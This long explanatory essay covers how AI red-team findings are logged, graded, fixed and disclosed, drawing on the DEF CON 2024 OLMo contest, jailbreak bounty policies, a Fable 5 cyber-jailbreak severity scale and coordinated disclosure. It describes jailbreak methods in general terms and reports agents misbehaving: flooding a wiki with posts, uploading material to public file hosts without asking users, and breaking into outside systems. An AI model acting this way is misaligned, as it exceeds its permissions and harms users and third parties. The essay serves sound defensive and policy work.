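A run of correct answers is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to think. After 300 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a run with no failures is 3 divided by the number of tries, so after 30 such tries the rate could still be about 10 percent.

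A single failure isn't enough to estimate the failure rate precisely. One wrong answer in 20 tries is compatible with a rate of roughly 0.1 to 25 percent, so a tester who reports "a 5 percent failure rate" is claiming too much. The wrong answer does show that the rate isn't zero, which is a good reason to record it and repeat the test.

These calculations assume that each try is independent of the others. If the sponsor has set the model to give its most likely answer every time, a tester learns little more from asking one question 300 times than from asking it once, and has to vary the wording instead.

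Small oddities added up in a real case involving OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone who came across a single post would probably have taken it for spam. The researchers could see the scale because the wiki kept an edit history, which they used to rebuild pages that had since disappeared.

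A company that records only what the law requires it to report could easily miss such a case. The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Attempts that failed

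Suppose eleven testers try the same attack. Ten make 30 attempts each and fail every time, and the eleventh succeeds on the first attempt. If the team records only successes, its log shows one success in one attempt. If everyone records their attempts, the log shows one success in 301, or about 0.3 percent. The ten unsuccessful testers had nothing that felt worth reporting, but the estimated success rate depends almost entirely on their attempts.

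Recording failed attempts also lets a red team compare one month with another. If testers succeed five times in 500 attempts in January and ten times in 2,000 attempts in June, the success rate has fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If they had logged only the successes, the model would seem to have got worse.

People forget to record their failed attempts, and those who want a bounty have a reason to leave them out, so it's better to have software record every attempt. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at DEF CON in August 2024 in which the organisers logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't make the model look worse by submitting only the conversations in which it failed. When the judges checked the logs, they found several reports whose arguments didn't match the participants' own data.

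### The fields of a good record

Testers can combine their attempts only if they tested the same thing, so a record has to start with the exact model version and how the tester accessed it. The name "Claude" alone is too vague, because it covers several model families, versions and modes, which people use through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most had a field only for the model's name, or left the rest to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that reports also need the version, access route and location, because laws differ from place to place.

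The settings include how random the model's output is, which tools it can use, and how the safeguards are connected. At DEF CON, participants attacked OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate filter called WildGuard. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected the filter more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted the model again with an added instruction to refuse, which the model could ignore, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. Participants couldn't see this, so they couldn't tell whether an attack had succeeded because the filter missed it or because the model ignored the instruction.

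The record should also contain the sponsor's instructions to the model and to the tester. Without them, a later reader can't tell whether the log has many privacy failures only because the sponsor asked the tester to look for them.

The transcript should cover the whole conversation, because something the tester wrote ten messages earlier may have caused the failure. A summary contains only the details that seemed relevant at the time. But in many places it is a crime to possess sexual images of children, even as evidence that an image generator produced them, and few of the 12 reporting systems offered any guidance about this. A tester who encounters such images should record which model failed and report the images to the proper authority without attaching them. A working weapon recipe may belong in a record, but only a few people should be able to open that record.

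A full record also includes the number of tries, the number of failures and the tester's verdict on each reply. The software at DEF CON did not let participants label individual replies as, say, safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in a text box. McGregor and colleagues think such labels would have improved the process more than any other change.

The policy field names the rule that the behaviour broke. Testers have no rule to cite if the developer never states what its model is for. OLMo's documentation for the contest said the model supported all common uses. One participant with a background in policy research took this to include legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made things up. The developer then changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. This resolved the contradiction on paper, but people who never read the documentation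 could still ask OLMo for legal advice.

Each failure record needs two severity ratings, one for harm to the person affected and one for harm to society. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm in one conversation but a great deal across millions. With a single scale, a tester would have to rate such a failure as minor. Both ratings are provisional, and someone other than the tester may change them later.

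The last two fields record who is affected and the finding's status. Those affected may include other developers whose models have the same weakness. The status shows whether the finding is open, under repair, fixed and retested, or accepted as a risk, and who decided this and when. Closed records should stay searchable so that people who weren't there the first time can recognise an old failure if it returns.

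### An invented record and what became of it

Here is how the bank's tester might record the wrong salary date. The customers are invented ones that the bank created for testing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday 3 March, 12:10 to 12:25 |
| Model and access route | Assistant version 4.2, through the mobile app |
| Settings | Normal randomness, all filters on, account lookup on |
| Instructions | Customer service instructions, version 11; tester told to check routine questions |
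| Transcript | Saved in full. Customer A asked when her last salary arrived. The assistant answered 20 February; the correct date was 27 February |
| Tries and failures | 20 tries, 1 failure |
| Policy | Answers about an account must match the account |
| Severity | Low for one customer, unknown for customers as a whole |
| Affected | Customers who ask about recent payments |
| Status | Open, cause unknown |

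Software can fill in much of this, so the tester spends perhaps three minutes on it. Nobody would delay a launch over this entry, since a customer who doubts the date can look at the account.

On Thursday evening a colleague asks the same question 60 times, gets 60 correct answers and records those too. On Monday morning, while a dozen testers are using the assistant at once, one of them gets four wrong answers in 80 tries. One of the wrong answers includes an amount as well as a date, and the tester recognises the amount as customer B's salary.

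Somebody now goes back to the transcript from the first Tuesday. The wrong date, 20 February, turns out to be the payday of customer C, whose account another tester was using at 12:15 that Tuesday. The assistant has occasionally been giving one customer another customer's data. This is the failure the bank most wanted to find, and it appeared without anyone attacking the system, so its severity goes from low to high.

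The transcript mattered because a note saying only "gave wrong date" would have left out the clue. Thursday's clean result was also useful. The assistant failed in 5 of 100 tries when several testers were active, but in none of 60 on Thursday, when the evening was quiet. If the failure rate had been 5 percent on Thursday too, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row would have been 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. This suggests that the fault appears only when several people use the assistant at the same time.

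A pattern in the log doesn't prove that the failures happen only when several customers are logged in, because a team that searches a long log will find some patterns by chance. Suppose the team checks 20 features of the records, such as the time of day and the customer's language, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking connected to the failures when it isn't. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false connection is 64 percent. The bank should therefore run new tests, perhaps 300 with one customer logged in and 300 with several. If the suspicion is right, it can expect about 15 failures with several customers logged in and none with one.

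### Short forms and long ones

A tester inside the bank has software to fill in the settings, but an outsider has to type everything into the developer's form. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's form for security flaws and 53 on one run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Of the 12 reporting systems they examined, nine had some way to publish a report, eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports.

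Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and the managers of incident databases. People who report flaws wanted short forms with few required answers, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a problem and send it to the right team.

Suppose 100 people notice a minor failure. If 60 would complete a short form and the developer could reproduce half of their reports, it would have 30 usable reports. If only 15 would complete a long form and the developer could reproduce 90 percent of those, it would have 13 or 14. The short form produces more than twice as many usable reports, but it also produces 30 that the developer can't reproduce, compared with one or two from the long form.

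A reporting form can also be too short to be useful. For *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) tried the reporting options inside Google's product. They found that a user can give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it. Someone with a universal jailbreak could therefore report individual bad replies but not the jailbreak itself.

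FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, eases the conflict by sorting reports with three initial yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the report concerns sexual material involving children. A yes to the last one stops the ordinary report and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an accidental failure doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. Only six fields are compulsory, though reporters with time can complete up to 30.

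The consultation led to several smaller changes. Reporters can answer "unknown" instead of guessing which version they used, and they can leave out their contact details. The label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as if the reporter was admitting to one. Reporters can also include a session number, which lets the developer look up its own log of the conversation and get most of the technical detail with little effort from the reporter.

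Sorting reports early can misclassify minor failures. On that first Tuesday, the bank's tester would have answered that nobody could exploit a wrong date, which was no longer true by the next Monday, and the form would have skipped the questions about attackers. A system that sorts reports early therefore has to make them easy to reclassify.

FLARE-AI can also send one report to several developers and databases, if the reporter wishes. At present, a person who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to complete five forms, and may well stop after one. FLARE-AI builds on a standard flaw-report template that Longpre and other researchers, technologists and lawyers from 24 organisations proposed in 2025. Under that proposal, developers would offer a safe harbour and accept reports about every kind of flaw, including those unrelated to security. FLARE-AI covers the same range of flaws.

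Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI brings in more reports or speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. These trials exposed confusing terms and missing options but didn't include a comparison with any other form. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European.

### How judges treated reports at DEF CON

A single odd answer can be worth logging, because a log entry only has to record what happened. Judges at DEF CON in 2024 rejected most reports of single failures, but that contest required participants to argue that the model had a flaw, and the judges had to decide whether they were right.

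Over two days, 495 people prepared 200 reports. Judges from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, asked whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted OLMo's documentation. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To manage the workload, the judges first checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. They sent most back at the first stage, usually because the report gave one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence that it was systematic.

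Every language model fails sometimes. In two well-known incidents, lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Each failure could reflect an error rate that everyone already knew about or a deeper fault, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which.

A participant could test whether the documentation was accurate by choosing varied prompts in advance and counting the failures. Suppose the documentation implies that a filter misses 2 percent of harmful requests, and a tester finds that it misses 6 out of 40. If the documentation were right, the chance of six or more misses would be less than one in 5,000. That calculation would not be valid if the tester had tried 400 requests and reported the worst 40, which is why the judges needed the full logs.

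After many contest participants submitted single examples, the judges introduced a $50 payment for interesting ones and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then submitted many single jailbreaks, which they could produce in bulk, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer was frustrated by each rejection but kept talking to the judges, learned to show broader failures and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments and would not have gone further without the stricter rule.

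McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on systematic failures but keep a way to recognise single examples, with limits so that the rules don't become too permissive. This account comes from the people who ran the contest, some of whom worked for OLMo's developer, and there was no second contest with different rules for comparison. The participants were mostly hackers who focused on getting past the filter. Reports from the general public would cover a much wider range of subjects, and McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't judge reports about medicine, for example, should consider prohibiting medical use.

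### The case against recording everything

Minor entries can take much longer to review than to write. If 30 testers each log ten oddities a day and each entry takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours a day. A serious finding could sit in the queue for a week. Security researchers gave Longpre and colleagues a similar warning about near-identical reports, and suggested grouping them by meaning instead of exact wording.

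A large number of minor entries can also give a false impression of openness. *How to improve your near miss reporting*, an article in the industrial safety trade magazine ISHN, argues that most near-miss systems collect two kinds of report: events too serious or too public to hide, and "softball" ones like paper cuts. Reporting something substantial tends to bring trouble, so people report trivial events instead. If a manager sets a target of five entries a week, people will probably meet it with trivial ones.

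The bank could avoid most of the reviewing by having someone look only when three entries within a month share a model version, an access route or a type of failure. That rule would miss some patterns, so someone should also read 20 random entries a week, which would take a little over three hours. The other entries would stay unread until a tester searched for something similar.

A more serious objection is that records can end up in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and conclude that a developer has a perverse reason not to acknowledge a report of a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave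 accept that the silence may have had nothing to do with legal risk, since a small or disorganised safety team would produce the same result.

The fear is sometimes rational. Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $5 million lawsuit. If the company has no record of the flaw, the plaintiffs win 40 percent of the time, for an expected cost of $200,000. If a record shows that the company knew and did nothing, they win 80 percent of the time, and the expected cost doubles to $400,000. If the company uses the record to fix the flaw for $50,000, there is no lawsuit.

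A company gains from keeping records of failures if it acts on them, but it has a reason not to write anything down if it doubts that it will. Logging minor failures complicates this, because even a conscientious company will rightly take no action on most of them. Noting the reason, such as "seen once in 400 tries, no harm likely, review if it recurs", gives the company some protection, though a judge might still read that entry less favourably after somebody has been hurt.

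### Learning from near misses

Much of the argument for recording small errors comes from studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe called one habit of these organisations a "preoccupation with failure". Staff report small errors because one may be a sign of a larger problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because researchers mostly chose these organisations for having few accidents, and others may have had the same habit and suffered accidents anyway.

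Recording minor failures helps only when they share a cause with major ones. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), writing about safety in the US military, say that analysing near misses may help reveal precursors they share with mishaps. The wrong payday and the leaked salary came from the same fault, but a hundred entries about the assistant's clumsy grammar would not have helped the bank find that fault. The bank learns more by grouping its entries by likely cause than by counting them.

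*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, which it defines as events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. It lists several uses for near-miss reports, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. It also notes that as of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

OpenAI adopted a procedure for uncertain cases in September 2026, after the wiki affair. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, and the company favours openness even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leaders. In one of the six cases, models had uploaded material to public file-hosting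 sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January, to get citations or search results for an image. Either upload alone could pass for an overeager attempt to finish a task, so someone needs a record that lasts at least three months to see them as the same problem.

Companies could learn from each other's near misses too. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write it. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says SAFE "confidentially collects and analyzes AI incidents and near misses", informs the people affected and turns recurring failures into shared safeguards. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that these safeguards could include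 reusable tests and detection rules, and that no single company should control the findings.

Under the draft described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report an AI system that gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report what an agent did even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. A confidential report would be due within four business days.

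Members would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and the credentials it used. This record would resemble the bank's but put more emphasis on what the agent could access. Stored credentials are worth stealing, so a company should cancel them before filing them.

The alliance modelled its system on NASA's aviation reporting system, and an NVIDIA executive compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. Pilots send NASA written accounts, which can spare them a penalty, while flight recorders mainly provide data for accident investigators. SAFE would ask companies for both an account and the recording. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that volunteer damaging details.

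*Flight recorders without immunity*, from the newsletter TinyFish, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and concludes that plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the evidence that members preserve. That seems fair to people an agent has harmed, who shouldn't lose a claim because a company filled in a form. But the legal risk gives companies a reason to interpret "certain near misses" narrowly, and a near miss that harmed nobody is the easiest kind to leave out.

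An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. But the companies with the most to report may not take part. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, were not members of the alliance.

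## Grading, fixing and publishing what was found

A recorded failure gets fixed only if someone accepts that it is a real problem and assigns someone to fix it. When an outsider reports a jailbreak, the developer usually makes most of the decisions that follow, and it often stands to gain from rating the failure as minor or saying nothing about it.

| Step | Who usually decides | What that party gains from a low grade or silence |
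|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The developer's triage staff | Less work, no bounty to pay, and no record that the developer knew |
| Severity | The developer | A smaller payment, a less urgent repair, and no admission that a safeguard failed |
| Owner | Managers, or two companies between them | Another team or company may pay for the repair |
| Fix | The product team | Fewer delays, and fewer complaints about harmless requests that a new filter blocks |
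| Retest | The developer | The finding stays closed |
| Notice to other developers | The first developer, or the tester if the terms allow it | Less publicity, while competitors keep the same weakness |
| Publication | The developer, if the tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement | No bad press |

Even an engineer acting in good faith who can't decide between two grades has several reasons to choose the lower one and few to choose the higher.

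### Getting a finding accepted

Many companies have no channel for receiving reports of flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. As of August 2025, 96 of them (36 percent) had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, and only 48 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that make their own models, only 8 percent lacked a channel.

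Some policies stated which AI problems the company would accept. For six of the problems, the researchers counted:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

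Companies were most willing to accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws or threaten their own property. Their most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven).

These counts are small, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but still fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The researchers also couldn't see private bounties. Even so, the exclusions are a poor match for the harms reported in the news. In a public database of AI incidents, 41 percent of those involving companies in the sample concerned discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about these problems. News coverage probably exaggerates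 the gap, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a stolen model.

A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for governments and for developers, including OpenAI. Both would probably benefit from a system that gave outside testers more credit and influence, but they also know the current one well. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many developers, yet Gleave reports that these developers dispute its severity grades, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

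The claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. In May, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty but gave an email address for reporting them. It didn't explain in either place how it would judge such a report.

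Google has given the fullest argument against accepting jailbreaks. Two employees wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and that a model may have infinitely many. Google excluded jailbreaks from the AI bounty it announced in October 2025 but encouraged people to report them through other channels, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

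The point about the user's own session is weak for dangerous subjects, because someone who gets weapon instructions in a private chat can use them on other people. The point about numbers is stronger. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, already public techniques. The researchers reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But even if Google is right, its reasons mostly count against paying for jailbreaks and don't explain why its product has no form for describing the method.

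Reports that are in scope are also hard to get accepted. Google's AI bounty received more than 140 reports in its first year, and about one in six led to a product change, roughly the same share as in its other bounties. Brown and Jaycox describe cases where even a clear report with a video wasn't enough to reproduce a failure. Staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries. A quick check would usually miss such a rare failure, so staff may reject a correct report unless the tester has recorded how many tries it took.

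### Grading severity

In June 2026 a disagreement about one finding kept a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, offline for almost three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what followed. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government, having learned of the researchers' report, imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

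Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its tests, weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company also asked Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, to review the report. According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris found the technique easy but argued that the model's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk. A one-word grade such as "serious" doesn't show whether it reflects how easy a technique is to use or how much danger it adds.

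Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version in July. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade combines scores on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
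- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the grade is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional grade, which the assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

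Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have scored high, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This way of measuring keeps developers from treating every leak of public knowledge as an emergency, but it makes a grade depend on how well other companies protect their models. If one technique works on five equally capable models, each developer could argue that its own model adds nothing because attackers could use the other four. All five could then grade the jailbreak 0. Assessors can avoid this by comparing what attackers can do with the model to what they could do if none of the models had the flaw.

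The rule against lowering a grade is useful, but a developer that wants a low grade can still get one earlier, when it scores the four questions. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably score close to 0 on the first question. That score may well be correct, but Anthropic would have a reason to want it low, because the finding had just cost it weeks of sales.

A similar problem arose when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what they described as a successful bypass of Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The definition is reasonable, but Anthropic was applying it to its own product.

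The new scale covers only hacking. For biological threats, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays on a sliding scale according to an internal rubric, at the company's sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that one developer might give its top grade to a finding that barely interests another. They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and it would publish how often it did so. Attackers could learn which details matter most from a published biology rubric, but an independent expert could apply a confidential one.

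### Finding an owner and making the repair

A finding can stall if nobody is sure who should fix it. For example, the bank's assistant may run on a model rented from a developer. If a tester persuades it to write a scam letter, the bank can blame the model and the developer can blame the bank's instructions. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies which build on other people's models either pass reports on or tell testers which model they use. The bank could also write into its contract who must answer within a week. Since its customers won't care whose fault the letter was, the bank should add its own filter in the meantime.

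The Fable 5 case is one example of how quickly a flaw can be repaired. By 30 June, 18 days after the government's order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted its controls that day. Researchers from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. However, the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

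Most findings won't be handled this way, because they don't take a product off the market. Piao and colleagues mention researchers who reported a weakness in several companies' language systems some years earlier. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies had made no repair at the time. Two cases can't establish how long repairs usually take, but we would expect this contrast if developers are quickest to fix flaws that cost them money until repaired.

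Anthropic intends to respond faster to jailbreaks it grades as more severe. For the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Grading a jailbreak too low would therefore delay the fix.

### Retesting

Anthropic's figure of 99 percent applies to the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the repair works against variants of it. Most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong until someone adapted the attacks to them. A developer that retests its repair only with the original attack could be misled in the same way.

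A 99 percent block rate also means less if an attacker can keep trying, since 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the few cases that still get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. A retest should therefore check both how many answers get through and how useful they are.

Repairs can also fail later. Brown and Jaycox noticed that an issue may disappear and reappear as training changes. Suppose a developer updates its model every month and each update has a 3 percent chance of undoing a given repair. The chance that the repair fails at least once in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or 31 percent, so a developer with 50 repairs could expect about 15 to fail. Software can easily rerun the original attacks after each update. The developer could pay the tester who found the flaw to try the variants,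 since that tester knows the flaw well and has no reason to want the repair to look good.

### Secrecy agreements

Testers who want a bounty for a biological jailbreak have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into a permanent private programme in July but kept the requirement to sign. The permanent programme gives testers the year-round channel that Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for a month later.

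Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit indefinitely.

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can copy it, and a repair may take weeks. Even after the repair, the same method may still work on another company's model, or on a model whose weights people have downloaded and which nobody can recall. Biological information deserves particular care because protecting people against a new pathogen takes much longer than fixing a software vulnerability.

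These reasons justify keeping the prompts and the dangerous answers secret, but not the fact that someone broke a safeguard in March and the developer fixed it in June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that let testers describe their work in general terms after the repair or after a fixed period, and let them warn governments and other affected developers at any time. Under the present terms, a tester who finds that one jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT may not be allowed to tell the second company.

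The same companies do without such terms elsewhere. In its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication, but Brown and Jaycox summed up its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, unless it sees a compelling security reason to wait.

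The clearest contrast is Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned. Anyone can report a jailbreak of that model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, whereas the biological bounty pays up to $35,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two differ because Anthropic needed to look open after the government's intervention. The greater danger of biological information could explain part of the difference, but not the rule about jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

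Strict terms can also discourage testers from reporting findings to the developer. Some publish on social media instead, so the developer learns of the jailbreak when everyone else does. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, one commenter on the technology forum Hacker News wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest", but that signing the terms was a lot to ask. Online comments can't show how many skilled testers stay away.

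### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products argued about secrecy for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately and agrees to wait, usually for a few months, before publishing the flaw. The company reproduces the flaw, repairs it and releases an update. Then the finder and the company publish the flaw. It gets a severity score and a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that anyone who uses the software can check whether they need the update.

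The waiting period protects users while the company works on a fix. Its end date also protects them, because a company that ignores the report knows the finder will publish anyway. An open-ended non-disclosure agreement removes that deadline by preventing the finder from publishing.

Waiting is also risky because other people may find the same flaw. If there is a 1 percent chance each week that a malicious user discovers a jailbreak, the chance rises to 12 percent over 13 weeks and 41 percent over a year. Secrecy is therefore safest when it is short and someone uses the time to fix the flaw.

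If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all, as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. People can also appeal decisions about a flaw. For example, someone who disagrees with how the Apache Software Foundation has handled a flaw in its software can appeal to MITRE, which manages the CVE catalogue of known flaws.

### Why AI fits imperfectly

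Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, explain why this system needs changes to work for AI. A software flaw is usually a mistake in the code, and two engineers can agree on whether it is there. Everyone expects an AI model to make mistakes, so a single bad answer may prove nothing. A report that a spam filter missed one email, or even thousands, leads at most to a small addition to the training data. It is much more useful to report an easy way to get any email past the filter.

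Disputes about bias are even harder to resolve. A tester may rely on an unrepresentative sample when reporting that a model treats one group unfairly. The developer may also dismiss a valid report by saying the model is within its normal error rate, and outsiders have no data to check that claim. In both cases, the developer holds most of the evidence and decides whether the report is valid.

People reach most commercial models over the internet and can't see which version they are using. After a developer changes a model, outsiders can't go back to the old version to confirm that a reported flaw existed. With ordinary software, someone can usually install the old version and check.

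Partial repairs make it harder to decide when to publish. A software update normally removes a flaw, so publication can follow soon afterwards. If a developer cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 40 percent to 1 percent, the remaining 1 percent might be a reason to wait, but it might also be the best the developer can do. The tester and the developer could agree at the start on a target rate and a deadline for publishing a general description, which would apply even if the developer missed the target.

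A publication date is harder to agree on when one jailbreak works on many models. If five developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of repairing it within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is only 33 percent (0.8⁵). Publishing on day 90 exposes users of the slowest developer's model, but waiting for that developer leaves everyone else's users uninformed for months. The tester could instead disclose that the flaw exists and name the developers who have fixed it, while withholding the method. This would put pressure on the slowest developer at less risk to its users.

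The other developers may never hear of the flaw. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive AI flaw reports don't pass them on by default. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information privately with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

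### An independent clearing house

Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and developers. Developers would first publish what each model is and isn't for. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description, and the panel would decide doubtful cases. To stop developers from escaping blame with a narrow description, it could expand to include common uses they hadn't foreseen.

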